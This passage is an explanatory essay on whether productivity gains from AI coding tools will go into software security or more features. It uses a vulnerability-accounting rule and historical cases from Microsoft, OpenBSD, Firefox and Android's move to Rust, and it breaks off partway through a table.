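# Will AI coding gains be spent on security or on more features?

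## The choice between more software and safer software

Software security is the work of building and maintaining programs so that attackers cannot misuse them. It takes time from the same programmers who build the features customers ask for. AI tools have made code much cheaper to write, and a software maker can use the savings to produce more software, make its software safer, or reduce its spending. The choice matters beyond the software industry because power grids, water plants, hospitals and payment systems all run on code, much of it old.

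A *feature* is a new function that a program offers its users, such as a payment button or a search box. *Hardening* is work that makes a system harder to attack without adding functions for its users. Much of it involves preventing or removing *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not, such as showing one customer another customer's records. Known vulnerabilities go into a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called *CVEs*. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the register's definition: a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. The *vulnerability* entry in NIST's glossary is broader and covers weak procedures as well as weak code, but the narrower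 definition is the useful one for counting. CVE counts leave out flaws that nobody has reported.

### How code reaches users

A programmer, or increasingly a *coding agent*, writes a change on a separate copy of the code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files and runs tests with little human direction. The programmer or agent then usually opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that other people review before it joins the project's main code. *About pull requests*, a documentation page from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists catching bugs before they reach the main code as one reason to use them. Once reviewers approve, someone merges the change. Later the maker publishes a *release*, a version of the program for people to use, and users or their IT departments install it.

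Teams can do security work at any of these points, but nothing guarantees it. In the draft NIST guide *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) observe that few standard models of software development address security in detail, so teams usually have to add it themselves. The table lists some of their recommendations beside the steps.

| Step | What happens | Security work |
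|---|---|---|
| Write | A programmer or agent designs and drafts a change | Work out what an attacker would try; check every input; avoid unsafe functions |
| Review | Colleagues read the pull request | Read the code for vulnerabilities, or run analysis tools over it |
| Merge | The change joins the main code | Test the running program, for example by feeding it malformed input; re-test for old flaws |
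| Release | The maker publishes a version | Ship with safe default settings; roll out in stages; keep a way to go back |
| Install | Users start running the new version | Tell users which flaws it removes and how to get it; keep collecting reports of new ones |

Booth and colleagues write that, in general, the earlier a team deals with security, the less effort it takes to reach the same level of security. A designer who spots a flaw on a whiteboard can erase it. After release, the maker has to produce a *patch*, a change to software that removes a flaw, and every user has to install it.

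A patch protects nobody until it is installed. NIST's 2022 *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* lists reasons why organisations wait. They may need to schedule an outage or test the patch with other software, and managers may resist the downtime. If the vendor no longer supports a product, no patch will arrive. Installing a patch can also accidentally change security settings and create a new vulnerability. The guide uses "patch" more broadly than the definition above, to include changes that add capabilities, and it lists the need to train employees on new features as another reason for delay. A software maker that puts a security fix and a redesigned screen in the same update may therefore delay the fix.

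### Three uses of a productivity gain

A *productivity gain* means more software work done for the same human time or money. Suppose a team of ten can now finish its usual year's work in six months. It could use the other six to build more features, or to improve security by repairing known flaws, testing neglected code or replacing the worst of it. Or the firm could keep output the same and employ fewer people, in which case the effect on security depends a good deal on whether the people who left were the ones doing the repairs. Real firms will mix the three. The tools don't determine the mix, because an agent that can build a checkout page can also search the old one for vulnerabilities.

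The *rebound effect* is a standard reason to expect much of the gain to go into more output. Economists use the term for the rise in use of something when it becomes cheaper to produce or run. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the idea to software: lower costs make it worthwhile to build programs that were previously too expensive. According to the paper, whether demand grows by more than the cost falls is an empirical question that the productivity argument cannot settle. The rebound effect could also favour security, since cheaper testing makes it worthwhile to test code that nobody would have paid to test before.

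The amount of code shipped is what matters for security, and AI tools also seem to increase that by less than the amount written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that much of the gain in coding is lost before release. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

Features and security compete for time, but a change made for security can also speed up development. The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system, where programmers have been writing new low-level code in Rust instead of C++. Rust is a *memory-safe language*, which means that by default it prevents programs from reading or writing the wrong memory, a type of error behind many serious vulnerabilities. Google adopted Rust for security, but *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that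 it also made the work faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

Google reported these figures about its own choice, and it did not assign languages at random, so some of the difference may come from which jobs went to Rust. But many of the same engineers work in both languages, and Rust's advantage in revisions has held since 2023. Vander Stoep says security used to mean more process, slower programs or later features. A rewrite that removes a whole class of flaws and leaves the code easier to extend helps with both security and new features.

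New features and security compete again wherever human attention is the scarce resource. An expert who spends an hour reviewing a new feature can't spend that hour reviewing the old login code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI effort is a poor substitute for human effort in the production chain, which suggests that expert time will stay scarce for a while even as code becomes easier to produce.

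### An accounting rule for vulnerabilities

Whether software gets safer overall depends on what goes into the stock of vulnerabilities and what comes out. *Vulnerability density* is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. With that, the rule is:

> Unfixed vulnerabilities next year = unfixed vulnerabilities this year + (new code shipped × vulnerability density) − vulnerabilities fixed

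A hypothetical firm ships 100,000 new lines of code a year with one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, and it fixes 60 vulnerabilities a year. After adopting AI tools, the firm ships 2.5 times as much code, and the new code has half as many vulnerabilities per line.

| Invented firm, per year | Before AI | With AI, same repairs | With AI, break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines shipped | 100,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
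| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 new lines | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New vulnerabilities | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 60 | 60 | 125 |
| Change in stock | +40 | +65 | 0 |

The firm's new code has fewer vulnerabilities per line, but its stock of unfixed vulnerabilities is growing faster than before. The stock will shrink only if the firm fixes more than 125 vulnerabilities a year, over twice its old rate of 60. If it keeps fixing 60 a year, new code must average 0.4 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines for the stock to grow by 40 a year, as it did before, and 0.24 for the stock to stop growing.

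The average density of vulnerabilities can fall even as their total number rises. Suppose the firm began with a million lines of code and 1,000 vulnerabilities. After one year with AI, it has 1.25 million lines and 1,065 vulnerabilities. Density has fallen by about 15%, but an attacker has 65 more flaws to choose from. A manager could truthfully report the lower density without mentioning the additional flaws. Judging how AI affects the total requires measuring code volume, vulnerability density and repair together, and a study of how often AI-written code is vulnerable provides only one of these measurements.

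One vulnerability per 1,000 lines is a round number, but a plausible one. Vander Stoep puts the historical density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines. The figure for Rust is 0.2 per million. That estimate rests on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to search the newer code. Still, even if the true density were a hundred times higher, it would be a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. Other kinds of vulnerability, such as a forgotten permission check, can occur in any language.

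The terms of the rule are less independent than the example suggests. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents can write much less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure, because they may copy its patterns. The density of flaws in new code therefore depends partly on the stock of old ones. Using the same tool, a firm with a neglected code base would add flaws faster than a firm with a well-maintained one, and fixing old flaws would also make future code more secure.

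Repairs can also require further fixes. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, a draft written largely by an AI model under Beale's direction, examined the history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every hundred fixes of all kinds led to about eight more within two years. At that rate, the invented firm's 60 repairs would lead to about five more, some of them because the first attempt was incomplete or broke something. Beale did not separate these two causes, so the figure cannot give an exact correction.

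The same data show how hard it is to estimate the number of remaining vulnerabilities from the number fixed. Fixes that earned a CVE ran at about 3,000 a year in 2024 and 2025, then reached 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. Taken alone, each fix reduces the number of vulnerabilities. But the kernel's maintainers assign a CVE only after a fix exists, so the count doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain or how many reports are still waiting to be handled.

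Finding a vulnerability does not reduce the stock at all. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, sets this out in a mathematical model. New code, along with such things as upgrades and configuration changes, fills a pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Discovery moves them from the pool into a backlog of known ones, and repair empties the backlog at no more than some maximum rate. If every finding is genuine, adding the pool and the backlog together makes discovery cancel out, which leaves the accounting rule: what comes in, minus what people repair or remove. (Deleting or rewriting flawed code counts as removal, even if nobody ever noticed the flaw.)

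When vulnerabilities are found faster than they can be repaired, the backlog grows. NIST notes that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are more likely to build an exploit for it. In Faghani's model, an early surge of findings can exhaust the existing vulnerabilities, after which the rate of new findings depends on how many vulnerabilities new work adds. The simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size.

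The starting stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities is unknown. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews a long dispute over whether a program's supply of them will ever run out. One study it cites followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years and found that reports of vulnerabilities in the original code became less frequent. But the median vulnerability had survived for at least 2.6 years, and new code kept adding others. Other researchers have argued that the supply is practically unlimited. The rule holds either way because it concerns the change in the stock, though if the supply is very large, a few thousand repairs may make little difference to what an attacker can find.

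### Severity and exposure

A count also treats all vulnerabilities as equal, though some are far more dangerous than others. Booth and colleagues recommend ranking each one by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much harm would follow. Faghani multiplies similar factors by how long a flaw stays open after a working attack exists. If the invented firm used its 60 repairs on the 60 most dangerous flaws, it could end the year safer despite having 65 more vulnerabilities. It could also reduce the total by fixing trivial flaws while leaving a dangerous one in its login page.

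Exposure also depends on where the software runs. Under the rule, a flaw counts once, in the maker's code, and stops counting when the maker fixes it there. But the flaw may remain on thousands of machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Some may be part of *critical infrastructure*, systems whose failure endangers the public, such as power, water, hospitals and payments. NIST notes that manufacturers in heavily regulated sectors may hold back updates to equipment that affects human safety until they finish extensive testing and certification. A vulnerability in such equipment can therefore remain long after the manufacturer has written a fix.

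## What earlier gains in programming productivity were spent on

High-level languages, shared components, faster computers and quicker releases all made software cheaper to produce or run before AI tools did. After each one, people built more software and made existing programs larger. Some of the gain also went into safer software, but nobody seems to have measured how programmers divided the hours they saved, so we have to infer it from the software they produced.

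### High-level languages and packaged software

The first programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine. A high-level language lets a programmer write something closer to a formula, which another program translates for the machine. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) wrote that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity and with more reliable code. He gives no measurement for this figure, so it reflects what experienced people believed at the time.

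The essay is better known for explaining why such gains run out. Brooks divided programming into accidental work, which exists only because of the tools of the day, and essential work, which means deciding exactly what the program should do, then designing and testing it. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the effort, eliminating all of it multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *a*). Output can double if half the effort is accidental, but a tenfold gain requires nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work remained.

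Brooks describes steady user demand for more functions, which could absorb the freed effort. People who like a program think of new uses for it and ask for additions. These make the program more complex, and Brooks thought complexity grew much faster than size, creating unforeseen states that became "security trapdoors". So although high-level languages made each piece of code more reliable, they also made it practical to build programs that were harder to secure.

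Brooks expected the mass market for software to matter more than any new programming language. If a thousand firms use copies of one payroll program, its developers are in effect a thousand times as productive. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, buyers of $50,000 machines adapted their payroll procedures to whatever package was available.

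### Open-source components

Open-source components took this sharing further by letting programmers use strangers' code in new programs for free. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, in a working paper that Willison (2025) quotes, estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. As *questioning the value of open source software* explains, their headline value of $8.8 trillion is what it would cost if every company rewrote every package it uses, whereas rewriting each package once for everybody would cost $4.15 billion. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored their work. Its own article, *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the $8.8 trillion figure.

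Programmers used the free code to build much bigger applications. According to GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), 80% or more of the code in most applications comes from dependencies, outside code that a program needs to work. The median JavaScript project had 10 direct dependencies. Those had dependencies of their own, and among projects that recorded the whole chain, the median was 683.

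A flaw in a shared component spreads to everything built on it. One vulnerability in lodash, a popular JavaScript package, set off more than five million of GitHub's automatic alerts. Maintainers can fix such a flaw once for everybody, but someone has to find it first. GitHub estimated that vulnerabilities typically go undisclosed for a little over four years, but warned that its method probably overstates the time. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average time from a package's first vulnerable version to its first fixed one ranged from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages.

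### Faster hardware

As computers got faster, programmers could write less efficient code and still have it run acceptably fast. *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a 2009 article, reports that processor performance on one standard test rose 52-fold in a decade, but that the Windows print spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer, did not become 50 times faster. A Microsoft developer found that added functions, chiefly better security and notifications, had slowed the spooler by a factor of 1.5 to 4. Printer drivers with more functions slowed it by another factor of two, and the image of a page had grown from 1 megabyte to 96.

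Some of the hardware gain therefore went to security. Newer languages such as C# and Java use extra memory and processor time partly to prevent memory errors. In Singularity, an experimental operating system, two kinds of safety check slowed programs by about 4.5%. However, the spooler is only one program, and the article presents its broader explanation as hypotheses because nobody had systematically tracked how software's use of resources changed.

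Niklaus Wirth, a designer of programming languages, took a harsher view in the 1995 article "A Plea for Lean Software". According to *Episode 56*, a discussion of the article, Wirth complained that a text editor needed about 8 kilobytes in the 1970s and 800 in the 1990s, yet could do no more. Wirth also repeated a saying, credited to Martin Reiser, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. A comparison of two text editors can't establish what happened to software in general. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software* updates the complaint with the example of 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs. It blames poor security on both the quality and the amount of code, which correspond to vulnerability density and volume in the accounting rule.

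### Quicker releases

Under *continuous delivery*, a software maker publishes small batches of changes often instead of saving them for a big new version. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved partway towards this in 2011 by releasing a new version every six weeks. Baker's *rapid release process* (2011) says that before the change, new capabilities could be ready for nearly a year before users got them. These figures measure waiting time, not how much labour the change saved.

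Mozilla said at the time that it wanted to get features and improvements to users faster. A quick release process also delivers security patches. When a contestant at the hacking competition Pwn2Own broke into Firefox, Mozilla shipped a fix in less than 21 hours, as it recounts in *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security*.

### When cheaper software takes more work

The rebound effect helps explain why programmers often didn't use earlier productivity gains to finish early. Whether they end up working more or less in total depends on the *elasticity* of demand, roughly the percentage by which demand rises when cost falls by one per cent.

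Suppose a firm builds 100 features a year at ten programmer-days each, and a new tool halves the time per feature to five days. With a constant elasticity *e*, this multiplies the number of features by 2 to the power *e*.

| | Elasticity | Features per year | Programmer-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| After, weak response | 0.5 | 141 | 707 |
| After, proportional response | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
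| After, strong response | 1.5 | 283 | 1,414 |

Total programming time rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Economists call that outcome the Jevons paradox, and *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* applies it to software only as a rule of thumb. But the number of features rises in every row, including the one where the firm needs fewer programmers. If each feature carries as many vulnerabilities as before, even the weak response adds 41% more vulnerabilities a year. In that case, the firm has 293 spare programmer-days, which it could spend on hardening. With the strong response, it is 414 programmer-days short and may be tempted to take them from security work.

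Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for software as a whole. *Spending Moore's Dividend* describes a cycle in which faster processors led to more features, which led to larger development teams. That would fit an elasticity above 1, but the article doesn't separate the effect of cheaper computing from other reasons the industry grew. The open-source estimate doesn't account for elasticity, because it is the cost of replacing everything firms now use, and many firms would presumably do without some of it.

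Growth in software may also stop. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (Dorner, Capraro and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 years of records from 172,833 projects. Earlier researchers had described open source as growing quadratically or exponentially. Dorner and colleagues found exponential growth at first, then a decline after 2013 in lines added, individual changes, contributors and new projects. They aren't sure whether open source really slowed down or whether Open Hub, the index that supplied the records, stopped being representative.

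### Vulnerabilities in growing programs

Individual programs that stay in use tend to keep growing. *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) describes a single kernel release in which developers added 837,732 lines and removed 253,255. It also puts the kernel at around 18 million lines of C in 2020. *Analysis and Visualization of the Linux Kernel's Software Evolution* (Hansen, Damerau and colleagues, 2026) puts it at more than 40 million lines, but the two counts may not cover the same files, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

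*Is Kernel Code Different From Non-Kernel Code?* (2022) reports that kernel code in the BSD family of operating systems grew by a median of 7.15% a year, enough to double in about ten years. The rest of the code in these systems grew slightly more slowly, at 6.19%, even though kernel engineers are said to be especially keen on deleting code.

It's harder to tell what growth did to security, because people also got better at looking for vulnerabilities. *M-STAR* (2018) examined vulnerabilities reported in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and found that the rate had not fallen, and if anything had risen, even in software that had been stable for years. The paper attributes this to people looking more. Reports for OpenBSD's original code, by contrast, fell. Neither record shows how much of the trend came from the number of flaws in the code and how much from the effort people put into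 finding them.

One remedy is to run the same automatic search over every version of a program. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) did this for versions of the Linux kernel released between 2003 and 2011. It searched for about a dozen kinds of mistake, such as using memory after freeing it or forgetting to release a lock. The kernel more than doubled in size over the period, but the number of faults per line fell. Developers introduced these faults at a rising rate, but the rate at which they removed them rose slightly faster.

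Attention seems to have made some of the difference. A 2001 study found up to seven times as many of certain kinds of fault in Linux's drivers, the code that operates particular devices, as in other parts of the kernel. The finding prompted a lot of work on drivers, and by the end of the later study their fault rate was below that of some other parts. Most of the faults are not vulnerabilities, though at least one type has given an attacker full control of a machine. Palix and colleagues also took their list of fault types from the 2001 study, so the kernel could have got worse in ways they didn't check.

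GitHub used the same approach to look for potential vulnerabilities in several thousand popular open-source projects. A line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce one as a line written in 2016. These are warnings from an analysis tool, and some will be false alarms. But if the rate per line did stay flat, new vulnerabilities grew in proportion to the amount of new code, and four years of better tools and training made no visible difference to how safely people wrote each line.

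Neither result supports Brooks's fear that problems grow much faster than a program's size, at least for flaws that an automatic search can recognise. Reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, seem to grow more nearly in proportion to its size. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found about one CVE for every thousand lines that developers added. Larger versions brought more CVEs, though the comparison covers only four versions.

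### The honeymoon effect and Firefox

New code has an advantage over old code because attackers don't know it yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) collected the release dates and disclosed vulnerabilities of 38 popular software packages, covering 700 releases. For each release, they compared the time from publication to the first exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases (62%), although it should usually be shorter if easy flaws surface early, as ordinary bugs do. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and the median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days. They call this grace period the *honeymoon effect*.

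The effect is real but not overwhelming, since chance alone would make the first interval longer about half the time if people found vulnerabilities at a constant average rate. Successive releases also share a lot of code, so the 700 cases are not independent. More strikingly, the study found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, which means finders were mostly breaking into new releases through old code.

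Firefox's switch to six-week releases let some of the same researchers test what happens when a maker adds features faster. There was reason to expect worse security, because methods built around rapid delivery leave less time for outside review. A US government assessment had also judged 6 of the 14 principles behind these methods bad for security and only 2 possibly good. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the rapid releases with Firefox's Extended Support Release, a slower edition for organisations that receives little besides security fixes between its yearly versions.

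| | Rapid releases | Extended support |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per release, on average | 290,000 | 4,700 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed while both ran in parallel | 465 | 420 |

Of the 465 vulnerabilities in the rapid edition, 420 also affected the slow one, so they were in the older code that the two shared. Across the whole browser, disclosures rose from an average of 22 per six weeks in the two years before the switch to 30 afterwards. The increase was about a third, but Clark and colleagues did not consider it substantial because the numbers varied so widely from one period to the next. They concluded that frequent releases may protect users because attackers have to keep relearning the code.

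The data show only that people did not find many vulnerabilities in the new code while it was new. The study covers less than two years of rapid releases. If flaws in Firefox stayed hidden for close to the four years that GitHub estimated for open-source packages, most of those in the new code would have surfaced after the study ended. Clark and colleagues say the new code surely contains vulnerabilities. New code's protection also depends on how long attackers take to learn an unfamiliar program, and an AI system that can read a whole code base may shorten that time considerably.

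Views from people closer to the work are mixed. *Rapid releases and security* argues that the switch to rapid releases helped Firefox overall. With another release always six weeks away, developers felt less pressure to push in half-finished features before a deadline, and security reviews could start earlier. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) points out that short cycles leave less time for testing, and that earlier research found that rapid releases fixed a smaller share of reported bugs.

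### Growth and neglect

As software grew, programmers added protective code as well as worthwhile features, so the evidence doesn't show that they used each productivity gain for features at the expense of security. *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) tracked checks that programmers insert to catch a program doing something it never should. In most parts of the kernel where the paper could estimate growth reliably, the number of checks that issue a warning grew about as fast as the code, and in some parts faster. These checks are mainly for finding bugs, so they are only a rough sign of security effort, but their growth suggests that developers didn't care only about features. Microsoft, OpenBSD and Android have also deliberately shifted effort towards security.

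The history suggests that making code easier to produce led to more of it. In the few cases where researchers held the search method constant, density stayed flat or fell. In Linux, repairs kept pace because people put more work into them. None of these studies recorded how many hours went to features and how many to hardening.

Some of the most quotable figures have the weakest support. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) repeats a 2005 estimate by the software engineer Grady Booch that the world writes about 35 billion lines of code a year. Booch assumed that there were 15 million software professionals and that 30% of them wrote code, at 7,000 lines each. Those assumptions give 31.5 billion, and nobody had counted the lines. People usually trace the claim that users rarely or never use about two-thirds of the features in their software to a 2002 conference talk by the head of the Standish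 Group, a consultancy. That is too little evidence for a claim about software in general. Unused features would still matter for security, because makers seldom remove a feature when they can't be sure that every customer has stopped using it, so any vulnerabilities in it remain.

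## Cases in which developers moved effort from features to security

In 2002 Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months so that its engineers could look for vulnerabilities. Two other projects prioritized security without taking people off features so directly. OpenBSD's developers audited their operating system in the 1990s and have put security first almost from the project's start. Google's Android team kept building features but began moving new code into memory-safe languages around 2019.

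### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft moved effort from features to security after a series of attacks. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) names three of them, the computer worms "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda. Steve Lipner, who managed the company's response to Code Red and Nimda, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was "pretty awful and chaotic" (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). In December 2001 Michael Howard, a security engineer, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Gates wrote the following Monday to say he loved the book.

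Gates sent the Trustworthy Computing memo to all Microsoft staff on 15 January 2002, and The Register printed it in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". His reason was commercial, because Microsoft was betting on a new platform called .NET, and he thought people would not use it, however good its features, unless they trusted Microsoft's software. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, also reports a Microsoft employee's claim that responding to a major security flaw often cost close to $1 million, though the writer could not confirm this.

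In early 2002, Microsoft's Windows engineers worked only on security. They followed the example of the .NET Framework group, which had done only security reviews and testing until its product looked fit to ship. The Windows engineers took training, searched the code for flaws and practised *threat modelling*, working out how an attacker might misuse each part of a program. Microsoft (2003) credited threat modelling with half the bugs found.

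Some of the hardening took features away. In Windows Server 2003, the team removed a function for discovering other devices and switched off or restricted more than 20 services by default, including the web server. It also wanted to delete some older features, but customers still relied on them, so it turned them off instead.

Gates had expected Microsoft's stoppage to last 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. Lipner said in MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002) that $100 million was probably too low, and that about 8,500 employees had put in 1,400 to 1,500 work years. Those figures are consistent with a two-month stoppage. According to Microsoft's 2003 account, more than 11,000 engineers stopped for ten weeks, which would come to about 2,100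 work years.

The push also delayed Windows Server 2003, then called Windows .NET Server, though it's hard to say by how much. eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* (2002) reported that Microsoft had first hoped to release it by the end of 2001 and had missed that date before the push began. It shipped in April 2003. Microsoft mainly blamed the security work for the 2002 delay, but analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) suspected that other development problems had contributed.

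After the push, Microsoft made security part of ordinary development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. A product team first gets a security adviser and sets its security goals, then models threats during design. Programmers then run code-scanning tools and test the program with malformed input, and a separate security team reviews the product two to six months before it is finished. Microsoft was making the process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Stand-alone games for very young children were exempt. Lipner and Howard say the benefits outweighed the costs but give no figures for the costs.

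### Microsoft's before-and-after count

Microsoft reported 9 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days on the market, compared with 40 for its predecessor, Windows 2000 Server, over the same length of time after release.

Microsoft wrote, rated and counted the bulletins itself. It had no "important" rating at the time of Windows 2000, so it later re-rated the old bulletins. Microsoft explained this in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) after critics said the two sets were not comparable. Re-rating was a reasonable way to make them comparable, but it means the size of the fall depends partly on the company's later judgement of its own flaws.

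A bulletin can also cover several vulnerabilities, and fewer serious bulletins don't necessarily mean better code. A flaw in a service that is off by default endangers fewer customers, so Microsoft may have rated it lower. Turning services off benefits users by reducing their exposure, but it doesn't improve the code. And 320 days is short compared with how long vulnerabilities can stay hidden. Lipner and Howard found the early results encouraging but thought it "premature" to claim conclusively that the process worked. In its first two years, the redesigned web server had only one bulletin, for a component that was not installed by default.

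Farrow, in *Musings*, a column for the computing association USENIX, writes of the 2002 push, "It didn't work." Farrow concedes that worms became less of a problem but says administrators still had to install patches all the time. The two accounts could both be right, because Microsoft counted serious bulletins for one new product, whereas administrators had to patch everything they ran, including the old versions.

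Microsoft did not keep security as its priority. In 2023 Chinese government hackers got into its Exchange Online service and read the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). According to GeekWire, the board also concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the ethos of the 2002 memo. The attackers used a stolen signing key, and when the review ended Microsoft still didn't know exactly how they had obtained it. A stolen key would not show up in a count of Windows bulletins, so that count could have kept improving while the company became easier to attack.

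Microsoft has since made a much larger effort, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports work equivalent to 34,000 engineers for 11 months. By Microsoft's own count, then, the effort took about 31,000 work years, more than 20 times Lipner's estimate for 2002. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes the programme as ongoing and now dealing with attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities.

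### OpenBSD and the age of flaws

OpenBSD has a longer record, which outside researchers studied to settle a dispute about whether finding and patching vulnerabilities does any good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, however many they fix. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD because its developers had long given priority to security. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline in that rate, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

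The researchers started with OpenBSD 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every vulnerability they could find up to November 2005 from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases. They went through the old source code by hand to find the version in which each flaw first appeared and the date it was fixed. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible version. They merged closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other, which left 140 vulnerabilities.

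Of these flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since then, so the old code's share of the flaws was roughly proportional to its size. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the expected time between reports rose from about 20 days at the start to 42 at the end. The model's estimate was that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by then.

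The median lifetime of 2.6 years (961 days) mentioned earlier is for these original flaws, counted from the release of version 2.3. It is a minimum because the flaws may have been in the code before 1998, and because those that nobody had found by 2005 would push the median up.

Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws. They also had to count several secret flaws as one when a single patch fixed them all in some of the outside software included in OpenBSD, which may have made the improvement look faster. Other choices made OpenBSD's improvement look smaller. The data exclude numerous vulnerabilities that its developers found in an audit before version 2.2 and quietly repaired, as well as protections they added that make flaws less harmful without removing them.

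The newer code was not clearly safer. Version 2.4, the first release after the starting point, had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million new or changed lines, compared with 8.6 per million lines for the original code. That version introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which accounted for 5 of its 14 vulnerabilities. Code written for security can itself have flaws, and it also attracts people who look for them.

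Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and found 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities. Vulnerability density fell almost continuously across the whole system, but in new code it varied with no clear trend. They concluded that the system had become more secure although its developers did not necessarily write safer code than before. The real fall is probably smaller than the measured one, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions.

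Shi and colleagues found a median lifetime of 477 days for OpenBSD vulnerabilities, about half the earlier figure. Theirs measures something different, because they included flaws in newer code and dated each flaw from the most recent change to the lines that the patch replaced, which can make an old flaw look newer than it is.

Neither study measured how much labour OpenBSD's developers spent on security. The project kept releasing a new version about every six months, so the security work doesn't seem to have disrupted its schedule, but it may have meant fewer features in each version.

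### Android and the arithmetic of new code

The Android team acted because memory-safety vulnerabilities were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. It had tried patching flaws as they appeared, adding protections that make them harder to exploit, and searching for them with automated tests (Google, 2024). Each method was a continuing burden. The protections often conflicted with other product requirements, and teams needed constant pressure to run the tests and fix what they found.

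From about 2019, the team wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages and changed most of the old code only to fix bugs. Translating the existing C and C++ would have been a much bigger job.

This reduces the total even though most of the risky code is still there, because people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code. If vulnerabilities last *L* years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). Google's simulation uses an average life of 2.5 years. After five years the remaining share is e^(−2), or about 14%, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from an outside study of open-source software, the figure is 3.4.

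Suppose a code base has 250 memory-safety vulnerabilities that last an average of 2.5 years. At that rate, the team removes about 100 a year, so the total stays at 250 if new code adds 100 a year. The table shows what happens if the team reduces only the number it adds.

| New vulnerabilities per year | Total now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
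| 50 | 250 | 209 | 163 | 142 |
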